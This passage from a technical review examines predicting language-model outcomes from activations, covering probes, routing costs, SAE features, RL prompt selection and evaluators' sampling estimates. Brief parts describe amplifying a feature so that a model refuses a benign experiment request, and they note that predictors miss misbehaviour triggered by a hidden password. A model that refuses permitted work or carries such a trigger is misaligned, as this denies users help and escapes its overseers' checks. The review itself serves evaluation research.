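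A probe that had learned only the phrasing of one benchmark should fail on another. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the competition problems in MATH and tested them on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. For six of seven models and settings, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73, compared with 0.63 to 0.77 for probes trained on GSM8K itself. Probes trained on GSM8K transferred less well to MATH, especially for GPT-OSS-20B, where the AUROC on MATH fell from about 0.85 to between 0.54 and 0.66. The probes seem to have learned something more general than phrasing, but it could still be how hard a problem is for any model.

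How much the activations add also depends on the text-only baseline. *PreMaQ*'s experiment on choosing between models used a stronger baseline than word frequencies. For each of 1,534 programming tasks that at least two of their four models had solved, Wakamatsu and colleagues tried to pick the model whose code would have the best combined score for code smells and maintainability. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect choice 100%, always picking the model with the best average scored 17.2%.

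| Forecasts used to choose the model | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | 49.6% |
| Activations | 59.5% |
| Average of both | 60.7% |

The prompt embedding is a vector that a separate small model computes from the prompt's text. Each of the four code-writing models had its own predictor, trained on that model's past results, so even without access to activations, the text-only method could learn that one model writes tidier code than another for a certain kind of task.

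The activations apparently already contained most of the useful information in the embedding. Adding the embedding to the activations improved the result by only 1.2 percentage points, while adding the activations to the embedding improved it by 11.1. Wakamatsu and colleagues tested only one embedding model, and a larger one might narrow the gap. They describe the two sources as complementary because the sources led to different choices on 39.9% of the tasks.

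*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much the baseline can matter. Its probes predicted whether a looped model, which passes its activations through the same layers several times, would reach the correct result. They used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer, so this wasn't a pure forecast, but the sample included only answers that hadn't yet stated a result. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline using simple surface features and 0.641 for one using the word frequencies of the prompt and the same 48 tokens. The activations' apparent contribution was about half as large against the better baseline.

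### Forecasts from another model's activations

A predictor that uses a language model's activations could beat even a strong text-only baseline without picking up anything about how that model tends to answer. The activations may only describe the prompt more fully than the embedding model's output does. Researchers can test this by forecasting one model's answers from another model's activations.

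He and Jiralerspong did this for the average activation over an answer. They passed each prompt through Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, and used its activations to forecast those of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The table gives R-squared after training on 100,000 prompts.

| Answers forecast | Predictor | From the model's own activations | From Qwen2.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | neural network | 0.856 | 0.806 |
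| Qwen3.5-9B | ridge regression | 0.785 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-4-12B | neural network | 0.846 | 0.819 |
| Gemma-4-12B | ridge regression | 0.771 | 0.752 |

Qwen2.5 can't contain Gemma's tendencies, since a different company trained Gemma on different data. Yet Qwen2.5's activations gave 97% of the R-squared that Gemma's own did. Most of what the predictors capture must therefore be information that both models extract from the prompt, such as the topic and the kind of answer it calls for. The remainder may still matter. When predicting Qwen3.5, switching to Qwen2.5's activations raised the unexplained variation by about a third, from 0.144 to 0.194. Some of that increase could come from Qwen3.5's own tendency, and some from Qwen2.5 extracting less information from the prompt. He and Jiralerspong report no text-only baseline, so it isn't clear how much a good text embedding would have explained.

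The same result is encouraging for forecasting closed models. This method wouldn't work on them because it needs their activations as training targets, but a probe for correct answers needs only their answers as labels.

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, trained such probes for 11 large models, several of them closed, using the activations of six open ones. Activations from Qwen3.5-122B gave the best forecasts for all 11, with AUROCs from 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4. Their full predictor averaged 0.856, and the best text-based one averaged 0.804. In several cases another model's activations predicted a model's success better than its own did. (The questions came from ten benchmarks, so some of every score probably comes from recognising the benchmark. Both text and activations allow that.)

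In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) made the comparison with text fairer by matching model size. They predicted the success and answer length of larger models from the activations of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the "scout", and compared these predictions with those from a text-embedding model of the same size. The embedding model predicted success worse on every dataset where they compared the two. Its length forecasts also led to significantly more expensive choices between models on four datasets. On the other five, its choices cost more on average and were never significantly cheaper.

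The scout is not one of the models whose answers it helps to forecast, so its advantage over text-only baselines can't come from information about tendencies specific to those models. Likewise, a probe on a model's own activations may beat a text-only baseline only because a generative model's activations summarize the prompt well.

Another model's activations can predict answer length well because a question that leads one model to write at length usually does the same to others. For most of the models and datasets that Milios and Pal studied, the lengths of other models' answers to the same problem explained most of the variation in a model's own answer length. Sometimes the prompt's text is nearly enough to predict length. Text-only predictors did as well as the scout on BIG-Bench Extra Hard because each of its 23 tasks has its own fixed instructions, which identify the task. The scout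 was worst at predicting the differences between models, where their own tendencies would appear.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with fine-tuned models instead of probes. It trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge whether their own and each other's answers were correct, and Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. The models saw the finished answers, which made the task easier than forecasting, but the better reader again outperformed the model that had written the answer.

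### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a model's activations contain private information about its own success. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters factual and mathematical questions. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly from its own activations, from those of the other two models, and from those of an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. All the probes used only the question.

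On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But any two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Llama's activations show that Llama recognises a name, Qwen probably recognises it too. A probe on Llama's activations can then predict Qwen's success without any information about Qwen.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore rescored the same probes on only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On factual questions, probes using a model's own activations now did better than probes using the other models' activations, and this held for all three models. In maths, using a model's own activations still gave no advantage. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, probes using the other models' activations often did better.

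The advantage on factual questions is small. In an extended version of the experiment, which added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, probes on the three original models' own activations beat the best alternatives by 0.030 to 0.081 AUROC on trivia questions, at each model's best layer. Ashuach and colleagues also report these differences as shares of the remaining room for improvement, which implies AUROCs of roughly 0.53 to 0.59 for the models' own activations and 0.48 to 0.55 for the best alternatives. Private information should matter most on these questions, but a probe on the model's own activations did only slightly better than guessing.

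Even this comparison favours a model's own activations, because it includes only questions where Qwen's result is the opposite of Llama's. When Llama's activations show that Llama doesn't recognise a name, a probe on them will tend to forecast failure, which is misleading about Qwen on these questions. The advantage therefore doesn't measure what a developer would gain on ordinary prompts, where there was almost no advantage. It is still evidence that some private information exists, because the two probes would do equally well if the activations carried only what the models share.

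For maths, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes now look more like a measure of general difficulty. The researchers argue that the signal is specific to each model, partly because the probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human difficulty ratings did. But a problem can be hard for most language models without being hard for people, so this comparison doesn't rule out a signal shared across models.

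### The evidence from early layers

A model's first layers combine little information across the words of a prompt, so a forecast that works at those layers probably depends on individual words and short phrases. SPA ranks instructions by how often features for the target structure are active in the prompt. Its average correlation was 0.911 at layer 1 and 0.918 at layer 16.

Whether deeper layers predict better depends on the prompt set. In five of the six sets that Lee and colleagues tested, the prompts only request or demonstrate the structure, or leave it out. Over those five, the correlation averages 0.956 at layer 1 and 0.952 at layer 16, so the deeper layer does not improve the prediction. In the sixth set, which includes three instructions not to write comments, the correlation is lowest at layer 1 (0.687). The deeper layers may do better there because distinguishing a ban on comments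 from a request for them requires the surrounding words, but the set has only eight instructions.

Lee and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and a simple one might have done very well. Each of their four requests for an exception handler contains the words "exception handler" once. If a programming problem is 40 words long, those two words make up 4.1% to 4.5% of the prompt when it includes one of the requests, and 0% when it has no instruction. This percentage would have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the invented true frequencies used earlier, which rose from 2% without an instruction to 75% for the heartfelt plea.

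Forecasts of correct answers depend more on the deeper layers. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the best probes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, were at layers 20 to 28. Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage of a model's own activations on factual questions was about zero in the early layers, became reliable from around layers 10 to 15, and then grew. They suggest that this advantage comes from the model retrieving facts from memory, which happens in those layers and differs between models. They found no consistent advantage in maths at any depth.

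Familiar names and nouns seem to account for much of the rest. When Ashuach and colleagues removed everything else from the questions, probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy on factual questions and on MATH. They did not on GSM1K, presumably because the difficulty of a word problem depends on how its quantities relate.

### Features that detect and features that act

A feature can be active because of something in the prompt and have little effect on what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model produces.

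To classify a feature, they use the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among these 20. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They then measure how much more likely the best-ranked of the 20 tokens becomes.

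One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately doesn't steer the text towards the word, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had come just before. A feature at layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

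Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer. In the first half of the network, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Arad and colleagues used the same model family and SAE size as Lee and colleagues, so SPA's features at layers 1 and 9 are probably mostly input features. SPA also selects features by what activates them, and it never changes a feature to see what happens to the answer.

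Using late layers wouldn't fully solve this, because SPA counts features at every token of the prompt. An output feature affects the first token of the answer only at the last position, and at every earlier position it affects the model's prediction of the next prompt token.

Input features are good enough for ranking requests, but retraining could make them unreliable. If a developer trained the model to ignore requests for exception handlers, a feature that detects those requests could remain just as active.

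A feature with a low output score can still influence the answer, because later layers can respond to it. The research post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* shows this for early features in the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. It builds on work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request. Adding the direction makes the model refuse, and removing it stops the refusals.

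The post calculates how small changes at layer 5 would affect this direction at layer 15, and picks out the SAE features with the largest effect. It then amplifies one feature at a time on the prompt's tokens only, and lets the model answer without further intervention. One of the three prompts asks how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, which the model normally helps with. With a feature for infectious diseases amplified, the model refuses and warns of a "potentially dangerous pathogen". On another prompt, about hugging a person, randomly chosen features have much less effect on the refusal direction than the selected ones.

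This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature caused the refusal. But the authors wrote all three prompts to fall near the border between help and refusal, and they chose layer 5 arbitrarily. They also raised features to about the highest values found in ordinary text, so the results are weak evidence about the small differences between real prompts. They didn't measure how often the model refused, so their results don't establish whether the features would forecast that frequency.

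Amplifying a feature for infectious diseases is also similar to adding a mention of disease to the prompt. Amplification shows that the model uses the concept, but the concept can still come entirely from the prompt's wording. The refusal direction at layer 15 may be closer to a tendency of the model itself, since it reflects what the model has computed from the prompt and also controls the answer. A probe that reads such a direction should be more likely to detect when retraining changes how often a model refuses, provided the direction stays the same.

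### SAE features against plain activations

If a predictor needs to learn from past runs anyway, it could use either SAE features or raw activations. SAE features should help in principle, because a predictor built from a few recognisable concepts is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, mainly with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They trained a logistic probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five ordinary methods that used the model's activations directly.

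Since a developer can try several methods and keep the best, the researchers asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the final choice. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe won in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They didn't help on average when there were very few examples or when one class was rare. With wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than an ordinary logistic probe.

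On eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on ordinary text and tested them on altered text, such as text in another language. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the plain activations. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight features whose activations differed most between texts with and without the phrase concerned scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the AUROC on the altered text by 0.024. So a named feature, like a word in the prompt, can be only accidentally related to what the probe is meant to detect.

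These tasks involve identifying what a text contains, and forecasting what a model will write might be different. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that other researchers have found some benefits from SAE probes. On present evidence, though, a developer with labelled runs has little reason to expect more accurate forecasts from SAE features. Their main attraction is that a tool like SPA can find relevant features from a description alone.

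Such a tool also depends on features being active whenever their concept appears. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activate it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated it. In an SAE with a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2, 82 of the 1,347 features with a clear meaning were active on half or fewer of the similar passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

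In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The failures were therefore not due to flaws in the new passages.

The true share of clear features that are unreliable could be higher than about 6%. Tian and colleagues left out nearly 80% of the features they sampled, because these were too rare or stopped being active when the passages were shortened, and they say this may have favoured simple features. They also found that larger SAEs have less reliable features on average. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for maths, can fail to activate when a more specific one, such as algebra, is active.

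SPA uses only five features, so one unreliable feature could change a ranking. If that feature is active on "add an exception handler" and inactive on "handle any exceptions", the first instruction will score higher even if both work equally well. A developer can check for this by scoring several rewordings of each instruction, which takes only a few more prefills.

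## What the forecasts cost and save

A forecast saves money only if it and the runs that supplied its training labels cost less than the runs it replaces. Published savings range from about 10% to more than 200-fold, partly because some researchers compare a forecast with a full benchmark and others with a smaller sample.

### The time a forecast takes

SPA, which ranks instructions by counting features in the prompt, took an average of 42 seconds to score a set of four to eight prompts. Running the same set on all 427 programming problems took 9,892 seconds, so Lee and colleagues report that SPA needs only 0.4% of the time. But SPA analysed ten problems, not 427, and generating answers to those ten took 225 seconds. The overall factor of 235 is therefore the product of two smaller ones:

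9,892 / 42 = (9,892 / 225) × (225 / 42) ≈ 44 × 5.4.

Not generating answers accounts for only the factor of 5.4, because the factor of 44 comes from using fewer problems, which a developer can also do when generating answers.

SPA compares more favourably with sampling at equal accuracy. By the earlier estimate, sampling would need about 44 answers per prompt to match SPA's correlation at layer 16, which would take about 990 seconds, or 24 times as long as SPA. That estimate relies on baseline figures that are strangely uniform.

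Both forecasting and generation could probably be much faster. SPA took about 0.8 seconds per prompt, and generating each answer took about 4.4 seconds, which is slow for a 2-billion-parameter model. Wakamatsu and colleagues took an average of 145.7 milliseconds to pass a prompt through models of 6.7 to 27 billion parameters and save the activations. Their predictor then took 0.25 milliseconds, and training it took 14 seconds for each of the five data splits. Generation is also faster when hardware processes many answers at once. He and Jiralerspong spent about 400 GPU-hours collecting activations, including those for two million training answers. If that figure includes generating the answers, each took an average of at most 0.72 GPU-seconds, on newer hardware and with a 9-billion-parameter model.

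The saving depends mainly on the length of the answer. Suppose a prompt has P tokens, an answer has A tokens, and generating a token costs r times as much as processing a prompt token. If K runs share one prefill, they cost

1 + K × r × A / P

times as much as a forecast. For GPT-OSS-20B, Lugoloobi and colleagues list a provider's prices of $0.07 per million prompt tokens and $0.30 per million answer tokens, so r is about 4.3. The first row below uses the median lengths from the production record of coding requests described in the first section, and the other two are invented.

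| Request | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | One run ÷ forecast | Ten runs ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded coding request | 1,928 | 8 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| Short function | 200 | 200 | 5.3 | 44 |
| Long reasoning | 200 | 10,000 | 215 | 2,144 |

For the recorded coding requests, a developer might as well generate the answers. For long reasoning, even a rough forecast could be worth having.

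A forecast adds little computation if the model will answer the prompt anyway, because the answer needs the same prefill. The only extra work is saving the activations and running the predictor. Several predictors can also share one prefill. Wakamatsu and colleagues point out that a system already forecasting correctness from activations could add their code-quality forecast without passing the prompt through the model again.

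For comparing instructions, SPA makes most sense as a first filter. At the speeds Lee and colleagues measured, scoring 50 instructions would take about seven minutes and running the best five on the full benchmark another 2.7 hours, compared with almost 27 hours to run all 50. With only five instructions, SPA would save only about three minutes over generating ten answers for each.

### Labels and the break-even point

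SPA needs no labels, but a trained predictor can't make a forecast until the developer has run the language model many times to label its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 7,500 MATH problems for training and validation. They measured the success rates of the small Qwen models with 50 runs per problem, which comes to 375,000 runs per model. Their probes for choosing between models used five runs per problem, or 37,500 per model.

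Researchers He and Jiralerspong estimate that their whole project took about 1,300 GPU-hours, including failed and superseded runs. About 500 of those hours went to training and comparing predictors. A developer who wanted only one predictor would need far fewer hours, but would still have to generate the answers used to train it.

The break-even number of forecasts is

N = L / (m − f),

where L is the number of labelling runs, m is the number of runs that each forecast replaces, and f is the cost of a forecast measured in runs. The table ignores f, which is reasonable when answers are long.

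| Labelling runs | Each forecast replaces one run | Each forecast replaces ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 problems × 50 | 375,000 | 37,500 |
| 7,500 problems × 5 | 37,500 | 3,750 |
| 7,500 problems × 1 | 7,500 | 750 |

If a forecast costs a fifth of a run, the numbers in the middle column rise by a quarter.

The middle column is often more realistic, since a probe may rank prompts only about as well as one or two real runs. The last row shows the most practical way to reduce computation, because labels from a single run per prompt can be good enough for training.

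These calculations assume that the predictor keeps working. Retraining the model or changing how it is used can make the forecasts wrong. He and Jiralerspong warn that their predictors are specific to the decoding rule, the chat template and the limit on answer length. A developer who updates a model every month would therefore have to break even within a month, or run the new model on a few hundred prompts to show that the old predictor still works.

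### Choosing which model answers

Routing gives a developer an immediate use for success forecasts, since easy questions can go to a cheap model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options, namely two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. For each question, they choose the option i with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ − λĉᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ is the forecast probability of a correct answer, ĉᵢ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters.

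In this invented example, λ is 0.2.

| Option | Cost | Hard question: forecast | Hard question: value | Easy question: forecast | Easy question: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Large | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The rule sends the hard question to the medium model and the easy one to the small model. It needs calibrated forecasts because it subtracts a cost from a probability. If one model's forecasts were all 0.1 too high, the rule would send that model too many questions, even with a probe that ranked them perfectly.

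Lugoloobi and colleagues report that routing matched the accuracy of the most expensive option on MATH at about 70% lower cost. The table gives the cost of answering each of 5,000 test problems five times and counting the most common answer. The routing costs include the prefills for all the options.

| Choice | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
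| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Routing, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Routing, λ = 0.02 | 92.8% | $20.46 |
| Routing, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of the outcomes | 95.7% | $6.44 |

Most of the 70% saving is available without probes. A developer who used medium effort for every problem would pay 71% less than for high effort and lose 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Routing is more useful for reaching an accuracy that no single option offers, because different models solve different problems. With λ = 0, it solved 93.1% of the problems and still cost a third less than high effort.

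The last row suggests that better forecasts could save much more. No forecast could achieve the full savings in that row, though, because they depend on the developer knowing which sampled answers turned out to be correct, including those correct by luck.

The labels for these probes would have cost about $116, assuming that the 7,500 training and validation problems cost as much per problem as the test problems. Routing with λ = 0.10 saves about half a cent per problem compared with always using high effort, so it would recover the cost of the labels after roughly 21,000 problems. It would never recover that cost compared with always using medium effort, which is cheaper than routing.

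On AIME 2025, routing matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues report a saving of 37%, but their dollar figures ($1.15 versus $1.75) give 34%. The set has only 30 problems, and the result depends on λ. When they included prompt costs, routing with λ = 0.04 matched high effort, but with λ = 0.08 it solved two fewer problems. They found the matching value by trying many on the test problems, whereas a developer would have to choose λ in advance.

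Routing didn't help on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.5% of them by itself for $0.43, and routing cost $0.47 for the same accuracy. A developer could find this out by comparing the models' average scores on a sample of problems.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which passes the question through the cheaper model first and switches to the stronger one if the forecast is below a threshold. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a threshold of 0.6 matched the stronger model's accuracy at 17% lower cost. The rule needs only one probe and one prefill per question. Routing by how much each model's sampled answers agree cost $77.88 on MATH, because all five options had to answer every question first.

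### Tracking a model during training

While training a model, developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, and test some of them on benchmarks to see whether training is going well. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) replaced these tests with forecasts. They mainly used OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Their best predictor was a small network in which each layer also received the activations from the matching layer of the model. They trained it on one checkpoint's runs and applied it to later checkpoints.

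Testing a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter base model took 0.78 hours with generated answers and 0.05 hours with forecasts. The instruction-trained and reasoning versions write longer answers, so the speed-up was larger for them.

| Version | Collecting labels | Training the predictor | Speed-up per checkpoint | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 15.6 times | 12 checkpoints |
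| Instruction-trained | 35.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 61.4 times | 11 checkpoints |
| Reasoning | 112 hours | 2.6 hours | 231.8 times | 9 checkpoints |

The figure of 12 is calculated from the times above, and the other two come from Liu and colleagues. The break-even point hardly changes, even though the speed-up increases fifteenfold, because labels also take longer to collect when answers are longer. Collecting labels took about as long as testing eight to ten checkpoints in the usual way.

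The predictor has to keep working as the model changes, and its rankings remained nearly as accurate. A predictor trained at step 200,000 had an average AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one. Its forecast values may be less stable. In a second test, on the Apertus-8B model, a predictor trained at step 400,000 had a mean squared error of 0.138 on the final checkpoint, compared with 0.109 for one trained on the final checkpoint itself. A developer tracking a benchmark score needs accurate values because the score is an average over questions.

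Liu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to a checkpoint's weights.

| Checkpoint | Actual score | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Less noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

With the larger amount of noise, the score fell by 20.5 points but the forecast fell by only 6. Liu and colleagues see the forecasts as a warning signal for substantial degradation that takes little compute. The threshold would need to be sensitive, since an alarm triggered by a ten-point drop in the forecast would have missed this decline. The AUROC stayed at 0.76, so it did not reflect the problem.

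They also compared the predictor with sampling, which means running only part of the benchmark. They assumed 50 checkpoints and gave sampling the same total time as the predictor, enough to run 2% of the questions at each checkpoint. The predictor's error was smaller overall. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, for example, it was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for sampling. But 2% of the 64 test problems from the coding benchmark HumanEval is about one problem. With fewer checkpoints, sampling could use more questions at each, and below the break-even point the developer could run the whole benchmark in the same time.

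### Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for maths and code has the model generate several answers to each prompt, and a program checks them. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer by comparing its reward with the average for its group:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, write the probability of a mixed group of G answers as

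U(p) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the success rate. With eight answers, U is 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.83 at p = 0.2 and 0.34 at p = 0.05. A developer can therefore save runs by forecasting success rates and skipping prompts that are much too easy or too hard. The forecasts can be rough, because U changes little in the middle of the range. Gao, Kim and colleagues, in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, also found that the model learns most efficiently from prompts it solves about half the time.

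A forecast of 0.5 may only reflect uncertainty about a prompt's success rate. If a prompt is equally likely to be always solved or never solved, its expected success rate is 0.5, but it can't produce a mixed group of successes and failures. Sha and colleagues therefore average U over the possible success rates instead of applying it to the average rate.

Developers can also find suitable prompts without a predictor. *SPEED-RL* (2025) first generates four to eight answers per prompt, and generates the rest only if those suggest the prompt is useful. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* estimates each prompt's success rate from its earlier training runs. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) points out that separate estimates for each prompt don't share information and can lag behind the changing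 model.

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEEPS*, use activations to share that information. Before training, they pass every prompt through the model once, save the activation at the last position and find the prompts with the most similar activations. To forecast a prompt's success rate, they average its neighbours' latest measured rates, weighted by similarity. For example, if three neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the forecast is

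(0.9 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.46.

This method avoids the main drawbacks of a trained predictor. The labels need no extra generation, since training produces those answers anyway, and the forecasts change with the model because the neighbours' success rates do. LEEPS uses these forecasts for prompts that it hasn't tried or whose last group of answers was all correct or all incorrect, and it also reuses prompts that recently gave mixed results. Selecting prompts added about two seconds to each training step, or 1% of the step time for the larger model. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six maths benchmarks.

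| Method | Answers generated | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 369,000 | 45.2 |
| Discarding uniform groups after generation | 768,000 | 45.6 |
| Best earlier forecasting method | 369,000 | 45.8 |
| LEEPS | 369,000 | 47.5 |
| LEEPS, with random choice instead of neighbours | 369,000 | 45.9 |

The last two rows suggest that the neighbours account for most of the improvement. But these scores come from the best of several checkpoints, and some of the benchmarks are small, so differences of one or two points could partly be luck. Random choice is also a weak comparison, since neighbours found with a text embedding might work just as well.

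*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a small model to forecast prompt difficulty. Using its forecasts worked about as well as discarding uniform groups, with 31% to 34% of the runs. When rewards can take many values, the model forecasts their variance instead of the success rate.

*ThinkPrior* gets its first forecasts from a smaller model, which answers every prompt 16 times before training starts. Using these forecasts and discarding uniform groups reduced the answers generated in training from 8,256 to 7,381 (10.6%), with the same average accuracy on MATH problems. But the smaller model had to generate 4,000 answers to save 875. If each took as much computation as one of the larger model's answers, the developer would have to use them in five training runs to save any computation overall. They should take less, because the smaller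 model has 3 billion parameters and the larger one has 7 billion.

### Directing an evaluator's runs

An evaluator who wants examples of a harmful behaviour can use forecasts to decide which prompts to run. The WeirdChat test suggests that forecasts can rank prompts well enough to help. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts would lead to the behaviour, and 40 of those are among the 500 with the highest forecasts. Running those 500 would find 40 examples, while running 500 random prompts would find about five.

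The 40 examples don't show how common the behaviour is. They make up 8% of the selected prompts, but the overall rate is 1%. To estimate the overall rate, the evaluator must also run some of the other 9,500 prompts and weight the two groups by size:

rate = 0.05 × (rate among the top 500) + 0.95 × (rate among the rest).

The best way to divide 500 runs between the groups is to put about 76 in the top group and 424 in the rest, which gives a standard error of 0.40 percentage points. Choosing all 500 at random gives 0.45, and splitting them equally between the groups gives 0.48. Most of the uncertainty comes from the large group of prompts with low forecasts, so an evaluator who wants an accurate rate should run far more of these prompts than one who only wants examples.

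### Correcting forecasts with a few runs

Forecasts can also make a measurement more precise without deciding which prompts to run. The evaluator forecasts every prompt, runs a random sample of them, and uses the sample to correct the average forecast:

estimate = average forecast for all prompts + average of (outcome − forecast) for the prompts that were run.

Suppose the average forecast for 10,000 prompts is 30%. The evaluator picks 400 of them at random and runs each once. The average forecast for those 400 was 31%, but 22% of the outputs show the behaviour. The forecasts were 9 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 prompts is 21%.

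The correction removes bias even from bad forecasts, provided that the evaluator chooses the sample at random and didn't use it to train the predictor. Statisticians call this a difference estimator. Bad forecasts can still make the estimate less precise than simply averaging the 400 outcomes, so the evaluator should first scale the forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible. If σ² is the variance of the outcomes, ρ is their correlation with the forecasts, n is the number of prompts run and N is the total number, the variance of the estimate is then

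σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + σ²ρ²/N.

Forecasts can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often a model produces a structure. Suppose an evaluator computes forecasts for N prompts, generates outputs for a random sample of n of them, and uses the forecasts to adjust the estimate. The variance of the estimate is then about σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + σ²ρ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the outcome across prompts and ρ is the correlation between forecast and outcome. Without forecasts, the variance would be σ²/n. When N is very large, the second term becomes negligible, and the evaluator needs only 1 − ρ² times as many runs for the same precision. A correlation of 0.3 therefore saves 9% of the runs, 0.6 saves 36% and 0.9 saves 81%. With 10,000 prompts in total, a correlation of 0.6 would reduce a sample of 1,000 to about 664.

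This formula uses the forecast's correlation with the outcomes of single runs, which is lower than the correlation with success rates that researchers usually report. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a perfect forecast has a correlation of only 0.58 with single runs, so it reduces the number of runs needed by a third. The success-rate probes for Qwen2.5-Math had a correlation of 0.64 with rates measured over 50 runs. Under the same assumption, their correlation with single runs would be about 0.38, which would save 14% of the runs. The correction saves the most runs when some prompts nearly always produce the behaviour and others almost never do.

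### What a low forecast leaves open

A low forecast doesn't show that a model never produces a behaviour. Checking a forecast of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a single case, by the 3/n rule, and the forecast was meant to avoid those runs. Methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs don't yet solve this problem for long answers.

A predictor may miss cases absent from its training data, such as misbehaviour triggered by a password that no training prompt contained.

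A predictor that misses a small share of cases can still leave many undetected. Suppose 1,000 prompts in a million lead to a behaviour, and the predictor gives high forecasts to 900 of them. The other 100 are among more than 900,000 prompts with low forecasts. Running 1,000 low-forecast prompts chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any of those 100.

### Who can read the activations

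The company that trained a model can read its activations, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Customers and outside evaluators who can only use GPT or Claude through an online service can't.

Lugoloobi and colleagues calculated the savings from routing using an online provider's prices, but such services normally return text and not activations. To get activations, a developer would have to run all the candidate models, or at least pass every prompt through separate copies of them. The provider's prices don't include the cost of keeping those copies in memory, and the provider would still have to do its own prefill.

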